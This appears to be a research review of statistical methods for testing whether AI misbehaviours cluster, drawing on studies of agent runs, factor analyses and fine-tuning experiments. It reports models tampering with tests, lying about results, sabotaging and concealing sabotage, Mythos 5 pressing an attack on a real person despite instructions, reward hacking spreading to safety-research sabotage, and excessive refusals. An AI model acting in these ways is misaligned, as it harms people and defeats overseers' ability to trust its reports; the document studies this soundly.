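Pooling runs from different models can make unrelated failures look linked. Suppose a second failure had the same rate as the first in each of those eight models, but was independent of it within every model. With equal numbers of runs per model, each failure would occur in 13.5% of the pooled runs. If the two were also independent across the pool, we would expect both in 1.8% of runs. They would occur together in 5.9%, because most cases of each would come from Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

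Tasks can have the same effect within a single model. Suppose an agent attempts a hard task and an easy task 40 times each, and evaluators record whether it tampers with the tests and whether it lies about its results.

| | Runs | Tampers | Lies | Both | Expected to do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Easy task | 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pooled, ignoring task | 80 | 22 | 22 | 10 | 6.05 |

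A shuffle across all 80 runs gives a p-value of 0.03, although the two failures are unrelated within each task. As with capability groups, the evaluator can correct this by grouping the runs by model, task, and anything else that varied, such as the prompt, and shuffling the lying labels only within each group. The p-value is then 0.64.

Groups with only one run add nothing to the test, so many repeats of a few tasks are more useful than one run each of many tasks. Even with 43 runs of one model on one task, the test has limited power when failures are rare. If two kinds of failure each occurred in five of those runs, they would have to occur together in at least three for the association to be significant at the 0.05 level.

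The shuffle doesn't control for causes that vary between runs of the same task. An agent that makes an early mistake may get stuck, then both tamper and lie. Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities for every kind of failure. Grouping runs by length would help if the evaluator set the length in advance. But if tampering prolongs a run, grouping by length could hide a real link between failures or create a false one.

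The test also assumes that runs in the same group are interchangeable. When agents can find what earlier agents left behind, as in AISI's exercise, the evaluator should give each run a clean environment. If it is too late for that, the evaluator can treat all the runs that shared an environment as one unit.

### When one failure makes the next possible

Some failures can't occur without an earlier one. For example, an agent can't conceal sabotage it hasn't committed. Suppose it sabotages the task in 10 of 40 runs and conceals the sabotage in four of those ten. A shuffle gives a p-value of 0.002 for the overlap, but the result is trivial because concealment requires sabotage. The useful number is the continuation rate, the share of sabotage runs in which the agent also conceals the sabotage. It is 40% here, and the evaluator could compare it between models or tasks.

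Järviniemi and colleagues describe five stages of increasingly unsanctioned behaviour, from investigating an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code. Small differences in continuation rates compound across stages. If every run reached the first stage, a model that continued 88% of the time at each of the next four would reach the last in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for a model that continued 51% of the time. These results are close to the final rates for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the real continuation rates may have differed between stages. The stages also did not always occur in order, as some models delivered the code more often than they tried to influence a human reviewer, which is usually the preceding stage.

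A run can stop before the last stage for different reasons. In their reasoning, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other five models mostly wrote that going further would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 also often filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. If an obstacle or the context limit ended a run, the results for its later stages are missing rather than zero.

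When either of two failures can come first, their order may be evidence that one leads to the other. Suppose ten runs contain both sabotage and deception, and sabotage comes first in nine. If both orders were equally likely, sabotage would come first in at least nine of the ten runs only 1.1% of the time. But sabotage may simply tend to happen early in a run and deception late. To check, the evaluator can pair the time of sabotage in one run with the time of deception in another run of the same task. If sabotage comes first just as often in these mismatched pairs, the order reflects when each failure usually happens and is not evidence that one leads to the other.

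A more sensitive test is whether deception becomes more likely after sabotage. Suppose an agent deceives someone in six of 40 runs. For the step at which each first deception occurs, the evaluator takes all the runs that reached that step without earlier deception and calculates the share that already contained sabotage. If the shares are 20%, 25%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 40%, about 1.8 of the six deceptions should follow sabotage by chance. If five do, the p-value is about 0.01. This comparison accounts for when in a run each behaviour tends to occur, but getting stuck might still lead an agent to do both.

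Researchers can separate these explanations by changing an earlier part of a run and restarting it. During AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 had wrongly described the real people it targeted as simulated, which suggests that the mistake led to the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by editing a summary of the run to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the main target was a real person outside the exercise. They then restarted the run with simulated tools and separately asked the model about its situation.

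When given more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every observed sample. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The false description and the attack occurred together in the original run, but correcting the description did not prevent the attack. The model gave its answers in separate questioning, so they may not match what it assumed while it was working.

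### Testing which properties go with errors

Overdispersion shows that failures are concentrated, but not in which runs or kinds of task. If AISI had labelled 15 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as having a faulty prompt, for example, Fisher's exact test could test whether the nine affected runs were concentrated among them. At least six of the nine would need that label for the p-value to fall below 0.05. An analyst who tests many labels also needs to correct for multiple testing.

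Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for this problem. The analyst lists yes-or-no properties of the test examples in advance, such as whether the question is long, and divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. The procedure is then:

1. In the discovery set, calculate the gap in error rate between examples with each property and those without it.
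2. Pick a property at random, shuffle its labels across the examples, and recalculate the gap. Repeat this to make 100 or 200 shuffled properties, called decoys.
3. Choose the smallest threshold at which the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 10%.
4. Report a property that passes only if its gap in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points, with enough examples on both sides.

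The estimate in step 3 is

(L/K) × D / R

where L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of each that reach the threshold. With ten properties and 200 decoys, if six properties and 12 decoys reach it, the estimate is (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10, which just passes.

Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on a case where they already knew the answer. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions that required finding a code in a set of linked tables. Half of the questions needed a longer chain of lookups, and the model made 58 errors. JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published rates and compares each combination only with the other long-chain questions.

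| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Error rate on other long-chain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing extra rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 63.3% |
| Long chain, confusing extra rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 67.5% |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | 72.5% |
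| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | |

Repantis and colleagues note that the five long-chain results point to one common pattern. Flattened tables appear harmful when combined with a long chain, but the model made fewer errors on those questions than on other long-chain questions (last column). An analyst who acted on the reported combination might fix the table format for no benefit. Shuffling labels only among long-chain questions would avoid this mistake, for the same reason that shuffling within tasks does.

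JANUS confirmed no pattern in the failures on two public benchmarks. The model missed 66 of 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 59 of 115 from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents. None of the seven properties tested for MuSiQue or the 41 for LongBench v2 passed even the discovery stage. SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates, found a LongBench v2 group with 93% errors, but it searches so many combinations that some will have high error rates by chance. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one property had a gap of 36 points in the discovery set but only 5 in the holdout set.

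The null results are weak evidence that errors were evenly spread. In simulations with similar sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. It reached about 80% only when the gap was 36 to 37 points for the MuSiQue sample and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2.

JANUS also produced more false positives than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any finding would be false, and ran both methods with a 10% target. The table shows how often each method reported at least one property.

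| Examples | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | JANUS, discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled questions | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

The high rate for LongBench v2 comes largely from using too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property passes if its gap exceeds every decoy's. If no property matters and the gaps behave like independent draws, the largest of the 141 gaps belongs to a real property 41/141, or 29%, of the time. Ties and overlapping properties probably bring the actual rate below this. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the discovery rate from about 23% to 9.8%.

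The decoys are also unnecessary for yes-or-no properties, because the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact p-value for each gap. With these p-values and the same 10% target, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties in the controlled experiment and none on the benchmarks. An evaluator could therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg for discovery and keep the holdout check, which reduced false reports for both methods.

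## Whether misaligned behaviours cluster across current models

Two teams reported in 2026 on whether misaligned behaviours cluster across released models. Petrova and Burden found an average correlation of 0.54 between 37 behaviours. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found an average of only 0.107 between 33 evaluations. Both averages are higher than chance would produce, but one score accounts for 29% of the variance in another at a correlation of 0.54, and for only about 1% at 0.107.

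### A general factor across nine developers

Across Petrova and Burden's 24 models, the first principal component had an eigenvalue of 22.28 (60.2% of the variance), far above the parallel-analysis threshold of 5.34. If every pair of behaviours correlated at 0.54, the first eigenvalue would be 20.4, so most of the component reflects a broad tendency for scores to rise and fall together rather than a few tight groups.

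The loadings were positive for 36 of the 37 behaviours, and the highest was 0.963, for avoiding strategic deception. The lowest positive ones were 0.232 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and 0.365 for evaluation awareness. The models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on both, which leaves little variation to correlate. These two loadings may be low only because the scenarios were too easy.

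Self-preservation was the exception, with a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden write that models with higher general scores show less self-preserving behaviour, but their scoring rubric implies the opposite. A model earns a 5 for self-preservation by clearly supporting human control, for example by saying that its developers should keep a kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that the best-behaved models were slightly less willing to accept shutdown. The data support neither reading, because with 24 models the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.113 runs from about −0.49 to 0.30. Even the strongest negative correlation in the table, −0.260, has a p-value of about 0.22 before correction for the number of pairs.

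Petrova and Burden concluded that there is only one factor, because the second eigenvalue, about 2.9, was well below the shuffled threshold. That comparison is too strict when the first component is so large. If the behaviours had the published loadings on one factor and were otherwise unrelated, noise would produce a second eigenvalue of about 2.6. The observed value is slightly higher, which is weak evidence for a second factor.

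### What a column shuffle cannot separate

Parallel analysis shuffles columns, so it can't show why the behaviours correlate. A shared disposition to behave well would produce the correlations, but so would differences in capability, release date, training or the judge's impression of each model.

Suppose two behaviours correlate at 0.54 with each other and at 0.6 with capability. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the partial correlation is

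(0.54 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.28

About half of the original correlation remains. The result depends heavily on how closely the behaviours follow capability:

| Correlation of each behaviour with capability | What remains of a correlation of 0.54 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.73 | 0.02 |

Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between the general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index across 19 of their models. The average loading on the factor is 0.74. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, a typical behaviour would correlate with the index at about 0.72 × 0.74 = 0.53, and adjusting for the index would reduce the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36.

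Petrova and Burden estimate that capability explains about 52% of the factor's variance, based on a correlation of 0.72. With only 19 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the share could be anywhere from 16% to 78%. The index also measures capability imperfectly, so some of capability's effect would be counted as unexplained variance.

Release date is unlikely to fully explain the differences in overall scores, since GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored well above Mistral Large 3, from December 2025. The developer is a more likely explanation, because the correlation of about 0.78 between models from the same developer implies that roughly three-quarters of the variation in overall scores is between developers. The general factor could therefore largely measure how much effort each developer puts into alignment training.

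An analyst could test this by shuffling Petrova and Burden's released scores only among models from the same developer. Six of the nine developers have three or four models each, which allows almost three million arrangements per behaviour, ample for a permutation test.

The judge is harder to rule out as a source of the correlations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescored about 450 transcripts, and the comparison suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, the main judge, did not favour Claude models. But Petrova and Burden do not report whether two behaviours still correlate when different judges score them.

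### Weaker links among OpenAI models

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested models ranging from o3 to GPT-5.5, including small and coding-specialised versions, on a mixture of public benchmarks and OpenAI's internal tests. They also measured each model's capability as its average standardised score on science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (HMMT) and software engineering (SWE-bench Verified). They then regressed each evaluation on capability and repeated the analysis on the residuals.

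| Statistic | Before adjustment | After adjusting for capability | Middle 95% of 10,000 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.107 | 0.063 | about −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Share of the first component | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3% to 20.8% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual scores on a left-out evaluation | 0.288 | 0.165 | about −0.10 to 0.10 |

All six results are outside the range the shuffles produced. Adjusting for capability removed about 40% of the average correlation but left the first component's share almost unchanged, so capability alone does not explain the main pattern in these scores. If every pair of evaluations correlated at 0.107, the first component's share would typically be about 22% in a sample of 13 models. The observed share of 28.2% could mean that some evaluations are linked much more strongly than others, but a gap this size could also be chance.

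A few individual correlations were strong. The researchers' own test of beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, correlated at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and at 0.84 with DeceptionBench. Both correlations would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction across all 33 evaluations if the models were independent.

The models are unlikely to be independent, because they come from one developer and many are closely related. If the 13 models provide only as much information as eight unrelated ones, noise alone could produce a first component that explains up to about 28% of the variance, and the observed share would no longer stand out. The result for the average correlation is more robust, because with eight independent models the middle 95% of averages from noise alone would widen only to about ±0.03.

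A shared trend over time is a separate problem, and adding more models would not fix it. Scores on the test of beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If OpenAI improved many behaviours over the same period, those behaviours would correlate across its releases even if each improvement had a separate cause. Adjusting for capability would remove only the part of the trend that is correlated with capability.

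### Why the averages differ so much

A general tendency can vary more among models from several developers than among models from one. Suppose each score is the sum of a shared tendency and an unrelated part. The correlation between two scores is the shared variance divided by the total variance. If the variance of the unrelated part stays the same, the correlation drops from 0.54 to 0.107 only if the shared tendency's variance falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, or its standard deviation to about a third.

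A reduction of that size is plausible for recent OpenAI models. Versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini appear in both datasets. Their overall scores in Petrova and Burden's data were 4.53 and 4.28, where the full range was 2.92 to 4.66. But two models are too few to measure the spread among OpenAI's models.

Correlations can be weak even when the models come from different developers, however. Wang and colleagues compared agent-safety benchmarks on 18 models from eight developers and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept no factors, but this is weak evidence against a general factor. With five variables and 18 models, noise alone could give the first component up to about 47% of the variance. The results do suggest that correlations depend on the design of the evaluations as well as the range of models.

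| | Models | Evaluations | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 from nine developers | 37 behaviours in one suite, with one main judge | 0.54 |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 from eight developers | Separate benchmarks with different scoring methods | 0.22 |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13 from OpenAI | 33 evaluations with varied formats and graders | 0.107 |

Petrova and Burden used the same pipeline and five-point scale for every behaviour. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that a shared method makes results more alike. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that separated the models well and ranked them reliably. They used regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two claimed to measure the same concept and whether they shared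 a scoring format.

When the regression distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.526 and sharing a concept had one of −0.058. With three categories of format, the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. In these data, sharing a format therefore predicted that two benchmarks would rank models similarly better than claiming to measure the same concept did, such as refusal of harmful requests. Bias in the judge could explain this, but benchmarks with LLM judges also require free-form answers, and some models may be better at writing these in general.

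The choice of behaviours also affects the correlations. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. Petrova and Burden's list doesn't include this excessive caution as a separate behaviour. A cautious model could therefore do well on many of their behaviours at once, while its needless refusals would be largely missing from the correlation matrix. Adding several tests of excessive caution would probably lower the average correlation, even if the models stayed the same.

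A brief literature search found no reanalysis or replication of Petrova and Burden's factor analysis. The closest recent result concerns a single trait. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) ranks 14 models by how well they identify the task a user wants done, and measures how far the rankings agree across three kinds of task. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.62 (permutation p = 0.006), equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.43. On a shopping task that all 14 models could perform about equally well, their scores for identifying what the user wanted still varied almost threefold. A model's alignment can therefore be fairly consistent across settings, but this result doesn't show that models with one kind of misalignment tend to have others.

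### Changing one behaviour and measuring others

Correlations across released models can't show whether changing one behaviour would change another. Researchers can test this directly by training two copies of the same model differently and comparing behaviours that the training did not target. The copies have the same developer, release date and starting capability, so differences in these factors can't explain the result.

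The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training the finished model further, on examples of insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not. Misaligned answers made up 20% of the total on eight questions chosen after the researchers had seen results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

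Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A model counted as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code.

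The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three more did so in one run. Insecure code can therefore cause much wider misalignment, but not consistently across language models. Across 13 models, the effect tended to be more severe in larger ones, with a correlation of 0.67.

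Even the side effects did not reliably occur together. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the models TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Counting both runs of all 12 open models gives 24 cases:

| | Misaligned | Not significantly misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly less truthful | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Not significantly less truthful | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 24 |

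If the two side effects were independent, they would overlap in 13 × 7/24 = 3.8 cases on average. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.26 for the observed overlap of five. The test has little power, because only a complete overlap of seven would have been significant at 0.05. It also assumes independent cases, and two runs of the same model are not independent. Still, an evaluator who checked only for broad misalignment would have missed eight of the 13 cases in which a model became less truthful.

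The damage spread more consistently when models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 models tested became misaligned, but only seven became less truthful. Because all of them became misaligned, these results can't show whether misalignment clusters with untruthfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that reckless medical advice is close in meaning to their questions about safety and harm. Some of the apparent spread may be the behaviour that the training taught.

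There is better evidence that vulnerability is a stable property of a model. Six models became less truthful after both kinds of training, four after neither, and two after only one. Schreiber and Goldstein report a two-sided p-value of 0.072 and call the pattern suggestive. The one-sided value, which is appropriate for a prediction made in advance that the same models would be vulnerable to both kinds, is 0.045. The 12 models come from four families, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent models would.

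### Separating the trained behaviour from its side effects

The researchers also saved copies of the open models during training. In five of the seven cases of misalignment from insecure code, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before its alignment scores became significantly worse. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, showed no significant misalignment after eight of 40 training steps, although it had already learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other. Two behaviours can therefore appear at different points in training, even if they would be perfectly correlated in a test of only the untrained and fully trained copies.

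A finding of "no significant misalignment" doesn't rule out a small amount. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the copy of Qwen3-235B from early in training behaved much like the fully trained one, so some of the change may already have been present but too weak for the ordinary prompts to reveal. Early stopping also failed for medical advice, where no model could keep 90% of the trained skill without becoming misaligned.

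Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a related experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which started from reward hacking. MacDiarmid's team trained models on documents about ways to cheat in training tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, on tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety research.

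This timing is stronger evidence for a common cause than a correlation between finished models would be, because a single change in training preceded both behaviours, but it doesn't show that cheating led to sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the wider misalignment with a version of inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. The link may therefore depend both on whether a model learns to cheat and on what it learns about the context of cheating.

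### Training good behaviour in one domain

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They trained two models on the same data for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, one continued with standard data while the other was trained on conversations about health, with rewards for beneficial behaviour such as honesty and caution. The second model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the model did significantly worse on one evaluation.

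| Evaluation (higher is better) | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not being deceptive in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The results are hard to explain as practice on the test material, since a conversation about medicine does not teach a model how to respond to an impossible coding task. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on the same conversations from many domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial behaviour. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original rewards, which suggests that the improvement depended more on the rewards than on the topics.

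If each evaluation had an independent 50% chance of improving, 17 or more of 19 would improve only about 0.04% of the time. That calculation overstates the evidence, because the 19 results come from the same pair of models and are probably correlated. The published error bars reflect variation between each model's answers, not between repeated training runs. If chance made a model more honest or more cautious in one training run, many scores would improve together. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one run but not the other, so runs can differ substantially.

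The spread could also come from caution rather than a deeper commitment to good behaviour. In the main experiment, which used all domains, refusals on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. To address this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions that neither refused. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110.

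That average includes seven tests of the very traits that the researchers had trained. The average gain on the other 13 was 0.061, and some of the evaluations most relevant to clustering barely changed:

| Evaluation | Gain on questions that neither model refused |
|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | +0.218 |
| Deceptive use of tools | +0.072 |
| Scheming | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | −0.003 |

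More refusals therefore do not fully explain the improvement in reward hacking, but they may explain much of the apparent improvement in scheming and deceptive reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because training affects which questions a model refuses, and the remaining questions may be easier. Capability also rose, by 4.7 percentage points on GPQA and 7.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software-engineering test, and this could explain some of the gains.

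A last experiment suggests that earlier training can change how strongly behaviours are linked. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had already had the beneficial training, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by similar amounts, 0.31 in the first model and 0.35 in the second. But scores for general misalignment fell by 0.08 in the first and 0.36 in the second, so the damage spread much less in the model with the beneficial training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, because the comparison model had received none.

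### Connecting the experiments to the correlations

These experiments show that a single change in training can alter several behaviours at once, but not how much of the correlation across released models arises this way. Developers don't normally train models on insecure code or bad medical advice, and a cause with a large effect in an experiment may explain little of the difference between commercial models. The experiments also don't remove the problem of shared graders, since a judge may prefer the newly trained model's style.

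A direct check would test whether behaviours that are correlated across models also change together after training. If a common cause links deception and reward hacking in released models, training that reduces one should also tend to reduce the other, while behaviours that are uncorrelated across models should change independently. Jagadeesh and colleagues have most of the data for this test. They have correlations between 33 evaluations across 13 models, and changes after training for 53 evaluations, many of them the same. An analyst could measure how well the correlations predict which evaluations change together, then shuffle the evaluation labels to see how much agreement chance would produce. The test would need several different training interventions, each repeated with different seeds, because one trained model gives only a single change per evaluation.
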